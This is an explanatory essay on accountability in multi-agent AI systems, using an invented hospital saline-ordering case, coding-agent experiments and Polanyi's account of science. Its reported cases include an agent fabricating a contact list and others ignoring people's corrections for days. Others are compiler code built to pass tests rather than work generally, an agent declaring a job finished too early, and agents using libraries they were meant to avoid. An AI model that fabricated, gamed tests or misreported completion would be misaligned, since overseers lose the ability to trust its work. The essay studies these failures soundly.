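# Accountability in multi-agent AI systems that no single component controls

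## What accountability requires, and what is missing when no component is in charge

Accountability in multi-agent AI systems concerns who must explain, and bear the consequences of, what several AI programs do together. The question has become practical because organisations have begun to connect such programs within and across companies, often without a component directing the rest. When a single program errs, its operator is usually easy to name. But if four programs belonging to three organisations each do roughly what their builders intended and together cause harm, it is much less clear whom to ask for an explanation, what record to ask for, or who should pay. Political scientists and philosophers worked on the human version of this problem for decades before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

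### Agents and systems of agents

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model, today usually a large language model, that works in a loop: it plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a company database, observes the result, and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, does not count a system as an agent without this loop. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

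Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when their actions depend on one another's outputs. The link may be a message, a call from one program to another, or only a file that both can open. Such a system can behave in ways that cannot be fully predicted from any single agent's design, so testing each agent separately does not show that the whole system is safe. In their conversations with industry in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies still rarely connected agents on purpose. The main exception was programming, where one agent commonly splits a job among temporary worker agents.

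In an invented example, a hospital runs a forecasting agent, which estimates how much of each supply the wards will need, and a purchasing agent, which turns the estimates into orders. An outside firm runs a checking agent that reviews each order before it goes out. A supplier runs a fourth agent, which accepts orders and releases stock. All three organisations have signed the terms of the same purchasing platform. One month the forecasting agent estimates a need for 600 bags of saline and writes "600" in a field labelled "quantity". The purchasing agent copies the figure into an order, and the checking agent approves the order because the number matches the forecast. But the supplier sells saline in cartons of ten, and its agent treats the figure as a number of cartons, so 6,000 bags arrive. The hospital has a large invoice and nowhere to store the delivery, some of the stock will expire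 unused, and a clinic across town that depends on the same supplier waits nine days for saline.

Part of this arrangement already exists. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, within limits Walmart sets, though for now people represent the suppliers. The mistake is also an ordinary one. Two organisations use the same field name to mean different things, which Reid and colleagues call semantic divergence.

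### No controller, no owner, no overview

"Nobody is in charge" of a system like this might mean that it has no central controller, that it has no single owner, or that no person understands the whole system. People often conflate these claims, but one can be true of a system while the others are false.

A central controller is a component that assigns the work of all the others and can stop or correct it. The programming tools that split a job among workers have one, but the saline chain does not. Its checking agent could have refused the order, but it had no power over the forecast or the supplier's agent.

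Ownership concerns whether any one organisation has authority over every agent. The AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, shows how an owner can matter when agents do not correct their own mistakes. Agents from several AI companies share a group chat and a file system there. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four of them spent four days searching, even though people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. A person, rather than any of the agents, ended the search, and o3 was later banned from the Village. A system can also have a central coordinator but no single owner, if several companies agree to let one program assign work to agents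 that each company continues to own.

Understanding can be missing even when there is both a controller and an owner. The information needed to reconstruct a decision is scattered across several agents' working memories, and the agents may act faster than any reviewer can read. The saline chain is short, and one person with all four logs could probably explain it in an afternoon, but getting all four would be difficult.

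The absence of a controller does little to determine who should answer for a system. A company that owns every agent and chose a design without a controller can still be asked to answer as the owner, including for that choice of design.

### Accountability as a relation

People often use "accountability" to mean good conduct in general. The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, so that one could check whether a given European Union body was accountable. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or a journalist.

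By this definition, neither transparency nor control amounts to accountability, though designers of AI systems tend to offer them in its place. If the hospital published every log, that would help a forum, but nobody in particular would have to read the logs, and the hospital would still not have to answer for them. Bovens treats control as broader than accountability, because orders, budgets and incentives all direct behaviour without anyone explaining anything. A spending cap on the purchasing agent is a form of control, as was the ban on o3.

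He is less strict about consequences. They can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. But he insists that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, read Bovens as leaving four questions to settle in each case: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. None has an obvious answer for the saline order. The accountable actor could be the hospital, the checking firm, the supplier, or a company that developed one of the agents. It could be accountable for the wasted money or for the clinic's nine days without saline, and different actors may be accountable for each. On the third question, Cooper and colleagues argue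 that anyone harmed through blameworthy action almost always deserves a place in the forum, which would include the clinic. But the clinic has no contract with the checking firm and may have no way to make it answer questions.

An agent can explain its actions on request, but explanation is only part of being the actor in an accountability relation. The explanation may also be unreliable evidence, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the strategy it acts on. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent, whose identity may last no longer than a task. They conclude that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for it. On Bovens's definition that seems right, at least for current agents.

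### Cause, blame, liability and the record

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. The technician's commands helped cause the fall, but nobody would blame the technician. On the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, which Cooper and colleagues use, moral responsibility in the sense of blame requires fault as well as causation.

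Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and it can be separate from both. As Cooper and colleagues note, a party may be made accountable or liable because it has the money to pay or stands at the top of a hierarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against treating liability as the whole of responsibility, and the saline case shows why. The supplier might refund the hospital the same day under a returns clause. That would settle the liability, but nobody would have explained anything, and the same four agents could repeat the order next month.

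Auditability and attribution concern evidence. A system is auditable if it leaves a record from which an outsider can establish what each agent did and on whose authority. Attribution means tracing an outcome back to the agents, steps and people that produced it. Reid and colleagues divide attribution in two, because finding the agent that caused an outcome does not always reveal the principal it acted for. If several people's agents act through one shared login, the log may show only which login was used. A forum can use attribution to identify whom it might call, but even a perfect attribution does not establish who owes an explanation to whom.

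### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the difficulty of finding the responsible person inside an organisation "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson thought that blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together both distort what responsibility means, and argued for judging each official by what that person caused and willed. Bovens describes the same problem as it appears to an outside forum. Policies cross many desks and staff leave before the results appear, until conduct becomes a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. As Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum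 among them, restate her argument, many hands was one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating software bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and an industry that owned its products while disclaiming liability for them. All four could occur in the saline case. Organisations have developed partial remedies for many hands, but some of these depend on a chain of command, which the saline agents lack.

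Matthias's responsibility gap is a different problem, which arises when nobody has enough control over a machine's action to be justly held responsible for it. He starts from the premise that people are fairly responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the operator has control because the manual sets out what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. A machine that learns while in use upsets this division. If the Mars vehicle now chooses its own route from what it has learned about the terrain, and again falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that caused the loss. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on experience the vehicle gathered after landing. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might still answer for selling such a machine without proper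 warning, and many proposals for closing the gap start from earlier human choices of this kind.

The two problems are easy to confuse from outside, because in both a forum asks who is responsible and gets no name. With many hands there may be plenty of fault, but it is spread thinly or well hidden, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody is sufficiently at fault. If an engineer at the hospital knew that the quantity field had no unit and let it pass, the saline order is a case of many hands. If every designer took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the misreading, it begins to look like a gap. Telling which it is requires an investigation, so a company that claims a responsibility gap before anyone has examined the records is asking for a good deal of trust.

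### What is lost from one tier to the next

How far an investigation can get depends on the rules the agents' owners share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they may write together or accept from a platform. Open environments have no central authority, and any common rules are voluntary.

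Under singular governance, the organisation can inspect, change or switch off anything, and it is the obvious party to call to account. But with several agents instead of one, it can no longer easily tell which agent caused a failure. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete and still not show which step was decisive. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions, which is called diffuse causation. Better records help with the first two difficulties. Harm from diffuse causation can be attributed only to the participating agents together, though here they at least have the same owner.

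Federated governance has no such single owner. Each organisation's logs stop at its own boundary, and they cannot be joined unless someone has built a way to do it. No organisation can inspect how a partner's agent works internally, or test the whole system without its partners' help. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because an organisation cannot by itself take back a commitment that another has acted on. The shared rules can make up for some of this by requiring common records, allocating liability in advance and specifying who settles disputes, and the agreement can thus create what Bovens calls a forum.

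Open environments offer no such agreement. No party has the standing to issue identities to every agent, so an agent that has cheated one partner can come back under a new name, and no party can order a shutdown across the whole population. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. The lack of identities is already a problem, but some of what the report describes at this tier is conjecture, and it reports no observed cases of agents reshaping their shared infrastructure at scale.

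Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions, but their warning about customer service suggests that this is not always true. A company may build an agent to talk to human customers and treat the system as entirely its own. If a customer then sends an agent instead, the system contains a component that the company does not govern, even though the company has changed nothing.

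The saline order belongs to the federated tier, and the hospital's position the next morning is typical of that tier. Staff can read the logs of the forecasting and purchasing agents, but they must ask the checking firm and the supplier for the rest. They cannot return 5,400 bags without the supplier's agreement, though the platform's terms specify where to take a dispute. If the purchasing agent had found the supplier's agent through a public directory, with no shared terms and no verified owner, the hospital could have a complete record of its own two agents and still not know whom to contact.

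## How AI agents coordinate without a manager

The saline agents had no controller because three organisations had connected their programs and none ran the whole chain. Some programmers working within a single organisation have deliberately left out the controller to find out whether agents can divide a large job among themselves. Nicholas Carlini of the AI company Anthropic and Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, have both described such attempts. Carlini's agents produced a working compiler, while Lin's stalled until he gave them a hierarchy.

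### Sixteen agents and a folder of lock files

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. No agent directed the others, and Carlini built no channel for messages between them. The agents coordinated through a shared repository of the project's files and their history, managed by the software git.

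An agent claimed a task by adding a lock file, a small text file named after the task, to a folder of current tasks. The agent then worked on its own copy of the code, merged in whatever the others had finished, uploaded the result and deleted the lock file. A script started a new session in a fresh container, and the cycle began again.

Two agents sometimes claimed the same task. Teaching slides from UT Austin show the commands for handling this: each agent puts its own name in the lock file and uploads the file before starting work. If two agents do this at once, git cannot merge their versions of the file, and the slower agent has to try again. The agents therefore needed no authority over one another. They coordinated by mutual adjustment, each responding to what the others had already done, like the people in Michael Polanyi's image who assemble a jigsaw in sight of one another.

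New sessions started with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress notes in the repository. Otherwise he let each agent decide what to do, and it usually picked what he calls the "next most obvious" problem.

The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines, can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. However, it relies on GCC, the established open-source compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on x86 machines, and the code it produces is less efficient than GCC's even when GCC's optimisations are all switched off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits but didn't fully succeed. Towards the end, new features and bug fixes often broke code that had worked.

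He put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel is a single huge task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, and 16 agents were no better than one.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by changing the test. The new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it failed, the test could compile more of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Agents could now work on different bugs in different files.

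### Cursor's shared file and the planners that replaced it

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes Cursor's project to build a web browser. In the first design, agents of equal status shared one coordination file. Each agent had to lock the file while it checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status.

Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or wrote to the file without it. Even when the locking worked, they spent most of their time waiting. Twenty agents did the work of two or three. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, gives the figure as one to three.

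Lin then tried optimistic concurrency control, a technique used in databases. Any agent can read the file at any time, but its write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. Agents don't have to wait for each other, but they may have to repeat a step. This was simpler and more robust than locking, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem or for a feature from beginning to end, and work went on for long periods without progress.

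The replacement had three roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker finished one task and did not coordinate with other workers. At the end of every cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue.

Lin kept revising this hierarchy. In one version, he removed the judge and had a single agent plan the work, supervise the workers and decide when the job was done. That agent became overloaded and began doing the work itself and declaring the job finished too early. He also removed an integrator that reviewed and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. In the final design, a root planner divides the whole job and passes parts to sub-planners, which can divide them again, and each worker reports to the planner that requested its task. The system ran for a week and wrote most of a browser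 with over a million lines of code, which Cursor never meant for outside use. The root planner is not quite a central controller, since it has no information about whether anyone has picked up the tasks it creates.

### Did the tests replace the manager?

The locks explain only part of the difference. Each of Carlini's agents locked one task, which kept the others away from only that task, whereas every agent at Cursor needed the same file. But Cursor's agents still stalled after optimistic concurrency reduced the waiting.

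Carlini's tests may have served the function of a manager. They split the job into pieces and showed when each piece was finished. Late in the project, he also added automatic checks that blocked changes that broke existing code. The kernel episode is good evidence for this hypothesis, because the test changed while the model, the number of agents and the lack of a manager stayed the same. The agents were stuck when the test gave one pass-or-fail result for the whole kernel, and they started making progress again once a new test separated the faults.

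However, Carlini rebuilt the test himself. He also gave individual agents jobs that no failing test would have suggested, such as merging duplicate code, criticising the design and writing documentation. He was doing part of a manager's work, mostly through the tests. The results were weaker in areas the tests did not cover. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and found design choices aimed at passing tests rather than at general solutions. He doubted that the compiler would do well beyond its test suite.

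A later Cursor experiment suggests that agents don't need to see such tests. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes giving a new version of the planner system the 835-page manual for the database program SQLite and asking it to rebuild the program without access to SQLite's tests or source code. After four hours, different combinations of models passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, and all later reached 100%. The agents had other checks, including a strict programming language and agents that reviewed finished work.

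Hierarchy was not enough by itself either. The older system also had planners, but when it attempted the same task with the model Grok 4.5, it produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts (clashing changes that git-like software cannot combine) before Lin's team paused it in under two hours. Planners had unknowingly duplicated one another's work, and the code contained three separate SQL packages. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Among other changes, Lin had required planners to ensure that no two parts of the job involved deciding the same question, and had agents record decisions in shared design documents.

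Carlini's agents may have had something similar from the start. According to Lattner, the first major change to the repository set out the compiler's basic architecture, which followed textbook practice. Later agents could build within a design that was written down and familiar from their training.

That points to the task as a rival explanation, since a browser is larger than a compiler and its design is less settled. In Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin mentions two outside references for the browser project, official web specifications and sample screenshots to compare results against, but he does not say which of these the flat team had. The model could also explain the difference. Carlini reports that Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the model he used, could not produce a compiler able to handle large real projects, and Cursor's harness had moved from Opus 4.5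 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The number of agents explains less, because 16 and 20 are nearly the same. A larger team is also not always necessary, since Willison (2026) describes a person who built a basic browser in three days by steering a single agent.

Carlini did not report trying planners, and Lin did not report giving the flat team tests like Carlini's. On this evidence, good tests can probably replace a manager for dividing and checking work, but the tests did not determine the goal or ensure the quality of the design.

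### Centralised and decentralised teams compared

Controlled experiments can hold the task and the model constant. For *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of programming requests, each pair written as if by two people who did not know of each other. In "contradictory" pairs, both requests change the same code and the obvious solutions clash, though one solution can satisfy both. For example, one person might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization while another wants an option to reverse the order. In "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code must fit together, for instance by using the same format for data passed between them.

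With the model Claude Opus 4.8, tested on 85 of the pairs, both requests succeeded together at these rates:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent given both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent delegating each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, with the best messaging set-up | 32% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

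The delegating agent is a small central controller, and it handled contradictory requests far better than two agents working at once. Messages between agents helped somewhat but cost more. Some pairs agreed on a correct joint design but still failed, sometimes because each agent left the merging to the other.

Mediratta and colleagues also let each of the two agents check its work against the tests for its own contradictory request. Joint success rose only to 38%, while a single agent with both sets of tests reached 98%. Tests seem able to replace a manager only if they cover the combined result. Carlini's tests did, because every agent was testing the same compiler.

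Similar clashes occur outside the laboratory. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), a study of changes that coding agents proposed on the software-sharing site GitHub, found conflicting text in 19.8% of cases where copies of the same agent worked in parallel. About 42% of the conflict signals were structural, such as one copy deleting a file that another was editing, or both creating the same file.

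Decentralised teams find programming in shared code hard, but their results on other tasks are more mixed. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks, using the same tools and matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent, and decentralised teams scored 75% higher. On web research, decentralised teams scored 9% higher than a single agent, while centralised teams scored almost the same. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did much worse than a single agent. Averaged across all tasks and kinds of team, teams performed about as well as single agents.

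The same experiments found error amplification of 4.4 times in centralised teams, 7.8 times in decentralised ones and 17.2 times in teams whose agents never communicated. Kim and colleagues attribute the low centralised figure to a coordinator that checks results before combining them. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other features of coordination, such as efficiency, error amplification was no longer a statistically significant predictor of performance.

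*From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error more like an infection. In its model, an error initially spreads if the rate at which agents pass it on, multiplied by a measure of how closely the team is connected, exceeds the rate at which they drop it. The observed errors quickly reached nearly every agent where messages went through a hub or the agents were highly connected, and built up more slowly in decentralised teams. This may be compatible with Kim and colleagues' findings, which seem to show the opposite, because a coordinator that checks what it receives can stop a mistake, while one that accepts a mistake passes it to the whole team. In the saline chain, the checking agent compared the order only with the forecast, so making it the hub would not have helped.

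Some of the best results come from designs between the two extremes. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) ran about 25,000 tasks with teams of 4 to 256 agents. In the most successful design, agents worked in a fixed order, saw all the finished work of the agents before them, and chose their own roles. It scored 14% higher than a team whose coordinator assigned the roles and 44% higher than one in which all agents chose at once, though the two figures come from different models and team sizes. With a weaker model, fixed roles worked better than letting agents choose, which supports the alternative explanation that Cursor's agents stalled because of the model they used. Another language model graded the answers, so these scores are weaker evidence than tests of whether a program runs.

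In both Dochkina's fixed order and the turn-taking used by Mediratta and colleagues, agents could see others' finished work before deciding what to do. Carlini's agents could do nearly the same whenever they merged the others' changes. But strict turn-taking becomes impractical with hundreds of agents, because each would have to wait for all those ahead of it.

### Commitments between agents

None of these designs specifies which agent should deal with a failure in delegated work. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) proposes making this explicit. When one agent asks another to do something, the software creates a record called a commitment, which contains the requested outcome, the test for completion, the permissions, the budget and the timing. The second agent has no obligation until it accepts.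 From then on, it must do the work and report important changes, while the delegating agent must monitor the work, step in if it goes wrong and check the evidence before marking it complete.

An agent that delegates part of its task is still bound by its own commitment, so each agent manages the work it has delegated and no agent manages the whole. The software rejects actions that do not fit the state of a commitment, such as starting work before the other party has agreed. If a commitment fails, the agent that made the request can close it and look for a replacement, and the closed record remains available.

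Nguyen and colleagues tested the mechanism with teams of 16 agents on mathematics, programming and two sets of office-style tasks. For the office tasks, they divided the tools among the agents so that no agent could finish alone. Using GPT-5.4, the teams scored 72.8 and 79.4 out of 100 on the two sets, compared with 66.5 and 71.9 for the best rival method. With a much smaller model, the lead was 18.7 points on one set and 1.9 on the other. The mechanism did not help GPT-5.4 teams on programming problems that needed no cooperation.

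Nguyen and colleagues also calculated a "responsibility score" from four measures: how often agents reported a failure, how often they changed course after one, how often the change worked, and how much of the task they completed. The mechanism scored 82.8, compared with 72.6 for the best rival. Its agents reported every failure and changed course after 99% of them, but only 67% of those changes worked. When the researchers removed the delegating agent's explicit duties, the score for the office tasks fell from 72.8 to 60.4. Removing the duties of the agent that accepted the work reduced it to 50.4.

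"Responsibility" here means diligence in following up on failures. The delegating agent can ask questions, judge the answer and end the arrangement, which resembles the relation between a forum and an actor in Bovens's definition. But closing a commitment hardly penalizes a program, and Nguyen and colleagues write that the mechanism does not replace human accountability. The mechanism also depends on the terms the agents agree on. If the saline commitment had specified 600 without a unit, the supplier's agent could have reported 600 shipped, and the purchasing agent would have marked the order complete.

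### Who set the goal, the tests and the stopping rule

One place to look for responsibility is in the decisions people made when shaping each of these systems. Carlini chose the goal, specified parts of the design, and selected or wrote the tests. He ran the agents without internet access and with the program's permission checks switched off. His script restarted each agent indefinitely, so the agents could not declare the job finished, although one accidentally shut down its own loop. If the compiler mistranslated someone's program, it would be reasonable to ask Carlini why the tests had missed the fault, and to ask the person who relied on the compiler what they had checked. Carlini writes that he is uneasy about programmers deploying software they have never personally verified. Lattner tells his own engineers that they are as accountable for code produced with AI as for code written by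 hand.

At Cursor, Lin set the goal and rewrote the instructions between runs. During a run, people could stop the agents but not steer them. In one run, the agents used outside software libraries for parts of the browser they were supposed to write from scratch. Lin attributed this to his instructions, which had not ruled the libraries out, and he listed forbidden ones for a later run. For a time, he chose to let the judge agent decide whether to continue. In the SQLite experiment, his team chose the hidden tests and the four-hour limit, paused the failing run, and examined the finished code for cheating. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the tasks, the permissions and a cap on the number of steps, but used the benchmarks' grading.

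In all these cases, one person or team made the choices for the whole system. In the paired requests of Mediratta and colleagues, two developers split the choices. Each sets a goal and can test for it, but both tests may pass while the combined program fails. Unless the repository's owner requires a test of the combination, neither developer has obviously neglected anything. The saline order had the same weakness. The hospital decided what to forecast and the outside firm decided what its agent would check, but nobody had taken on the job of comparing the number of bags the wards needed with the number the supplier was about to send.

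## Coordination by mutual adjustment: Polanyi's account of science

Scientists coordinated their work without a manager long before programmers tried to make AI agents do the same. No office assigns the world's chemists their problems, and no one could read all their results, yet one chemist's findings are often what another needed. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi tried to explain how this works and why scientists can trust the result.

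Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote his essay as part of a political dispute with a British movement that Jacobs describes in *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951*. Its leaders, J.D. Bernal, Lancelot Hogben and J.G. Crowther, had taken up ideas that Soviet delegates brought to a London congress in 1931. They wanted the government to direct research toward practical social needs, which Polanyi thought would wreck science.

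### The jigsaw

Polanyi began by showing that scientists coordinate, contrasting them with a group of women shelling peas. The women would shell just as many peas if each worked in a separate room, so they are not coordinating. Scientists in separate rooms would continue for a while with problems drawn from what everyone already knew, but they would then run out, because new problems worth solving come from other people's results. He concluded that scientists coordinate by mutual adjustment, through the results they publish.

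Polanyi compared coordination among scientists to assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible with many helpers. If the helpers divide the pieces equally and work alone, few of any helper's pieces will fit together. If each helper has a full copy of the set, the team will do little better than its best member. They speed up only when they work on one puzzle in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next piece it makes possible.

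Polanyi then argued that putting someone in charge would paralyse the work. Nobody knows the final picture, so the helpers can only go step by step, and they do best if the person most competent to take each step decides on it. That person is whoever has been watching the relevant pieces and part of the puzzle. A director who made every decision would lose the use of this scattered knowledge, and the team could achieve no more than the director could alone. Polanyi thought the same was true of science.

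This follows only if the director makes every decision. A director who assigned three helpers to the sky and two to the border, then left them alone, might well be useful. Polanyi's earlier writing on industry has a similar weakness. According to Jacobs, he calculated in 1948 that central control of 100,000 businesses would cut their rate of production to a hundred-thousandth. Real planned economies did far better than that, probably because people lower down kept making their own decisions. But Polanyi had also accepted in 1941 that planning is usually the more efficient way to organise a small group. His argument is most convincing for large groups whose members know things that a director could not learn in time.

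### Overlapping neighbourhoods

Any helper can see whether a jigsaw piece fits, but scientists have to judge whether a finding is sound and whether it matters. Polanyi gave three criteria for this: plausibility given current knowledge, scientific value (a mixture of accuracy, systematic importance and the interest of the subject), and originality. The first two encourage conformity and the third encourages dissent, and he thought science needed both.

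Scientists can reject a result as implausible even when it comes from a good experiment by a famous scientist. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire transferred up to a hundred electron volts of energy to it, which, if true, would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiment, but none believed the result or thought the experiment worth repeating.

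However, no scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of science, so it is not obvious how scientists can share such standards. Polanyi answered that scientists can usually judge some of the fields next to their own, and that these areas of competence overlap to form chains and networks covering the whole of science. Scientists check their neighbours' work directly and accept the rest at second hand, by trusting neighbours who in turn trust their own neighbours.

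Suppose an astronomer, a spectroscopist (who studies the light that substances emit and absorb), a chemist and a pharmacologist form a chain. The pharmacologist reports that a plant compound lowers blood pressure in rats. The chemist can tell whether the compound was pure and whether the doses make sense. The spectroscopist knows little about rats but has refereed the chemist's papers, which rely on spectra, and knows that the chemist is strict. The astronomer, who uses starlight to work out what stars contain, knows the spectroscopist's work in the same way. So the astronomer has some reason to accept the pharmacologist's result despite being unable to assess any of it. If the pharmacologist became careless, the chemist would notice, and the other two would find out through the chemist.

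They would not find out if the chemist approved a friend's papers without proper scrutiny. In practice many chains connect any two fields, so another chemist might catch the problem. But standards can also drift without anyone being lax. Polanyi expected the overlaps to produce uniform standards "all the way from astronomy to medicine", but agreement between neighbours does not guarantee that. Suppose each field's strictness is scored out of 100, and neighbours notice only differences of more than 5 points. Astronomy could be at 80, spectroscopy at 75, chemistry at 70 and pharmacology at 65, and nobody would object, although the two ends are 15 points apart. This matters because Polanyi wanted funders to move money towards the fields where it yields the most scientific merit, and they need a common standard to compare fields.

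### Who answers to whom

In Polanyi's account, scientists answer to one another, with authority "established between scientists, not above them". Referees keep papers they consider unsound out of journals. Universities fill posts according to what other scientists think of the candidates, and Polanyi thought funders should award grants on the same basis. Distinguished scientists have more influence than junior ones, but an independent scientist has no superior. In Bovens's terms, a paper's author is the actor and the referees are the forum, and a scientist whose work they reject may not get a post or a grant. These roles can reverse, since the author may later referee a paper by one of them.

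Appointments also help allocate resources among subjects, as a planner would. Polanyi's example was the chair of physics at Manchester, which went in turn to Schuster, Rutherford, W.L. Bragg and Blackett. Each worked in what was then a rare branch of physics, from spectroscopy to cosmic rays. Polanyi thought the university had been right to look for the most eminent person it could attract, regardless of which subjects lacked a professor. Resources then went to new subjects as able people appeared in them.

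Since every mature scientist helps to exercise this authority, Polanyi held that each bears an equal share of responsibility for it. This is demanding for scientists but doesn't much help an outsider with a complaint. He also wrote that "no single person is responsible at first hand" for scientific pronouncements. An author can answer for a paper, and a referee for having approved it. But if a whole field is wrong and the resulting drug harms a patient, thousands of people each bear a small share of the responsibility, which is close to the problem of many hands.

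### What the mechanism needs

This coordination works only if scientists publish, because nobody can adjust to a result they have not seen. Scientists also need judges who are competent and at least partly independent. If the chemist depends on the pharmacologist for a job, the overlap between their fields provides little check. The judges need shared standards too, or approval in one field will mean nothing in the next. Scientists must also care about their standing, since a referee cannot influence someone who doesn't mind being ignored. Polanyi thought professional standards motivated scientists much as money motivates traders.

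Critics have especially doubted scientists' independence. Turner argues in *Science on Demand* that the funding system and other hierarchies effectively eliminated scientists' autonomy. Jacobs points out that even in Polanyi's own account, professional opinion rules out many lines of research, so people can lack a central director and still not be very free. Polanyi would probably have accepted Jacobs's point, because he wanted scientists to discipline one another. Turner's objection is more damaging because Polanyi's theory can accommodate funders that follow scientific opinion, but not funders that make scientists follow the funders' own priorities.

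### Planned research that succeeded

Polanyi claimed that central direction brings science almost to a standstill. In *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (2012), a sympathetic but critical study, Hartl raises the objection that Soviet science competed with Western science for a long time. Polanyi replied that the detailed plans for Soviet laboratories were not carried out, and that most Soviet mathematicians, physicists and chemists worked to the same standards as their Western colleagues. He cited a 1943 speech to the Soviet Academy in which Kapitza, a member, said that it is difficult to look even a month ahead in creative work. The state did intervene in genetics, where it imposed Trofim Lysenko's doctrines and silenced his critics.

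Hartl thinks this reply only restates Polanyi's theory, since a defender of planning can credit the same successes to the plans. That seems a little harsh, because historians could investigate whether laboratories followed their plans. But the genetics case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the state dictated the answers, whereas a planner could choose the problems and leave scientists to judge the results.

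Polanyi's evidence against this milder kind of planning was an episode he took part in. In 1945 Sir Charles Darwin, in a memorandum from Britain's University Grants Committee, asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Committees drew up lists, and the Society sent the universities its recommendations a year later. One was for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester ever mentioned it to Polanyi, who was a professor of chemistry there. He took the episode as proof that a central authority cannot effectively improve on the spontaneous growth of science. The evidence is much weaker than that, because the Society was only making recommendations and at least one committee member, Polanyi himself, had thought the exercise pointless from the start.

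Wartime research is a harder case for Polanyi's account. In a letter in *Autonomy Is the Pulsing Heart of Science* (2026), published by the American science policy magazine Issues, a contributor recalls that Vannevar Bush argued for scientists' autonomy after the Second World War by pointing to what academic scientists had done, with federal money, to help win it. Polanyi allowed that scientists may willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency, and he excluded the work of industrial and government laboratories. His claim is therefore limited to research whose outcome nobody can specify in advance. Large physics experiments are hard to classify in these terms because many people follow a common plan towards an unknown result.

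### Errors that neighbours share

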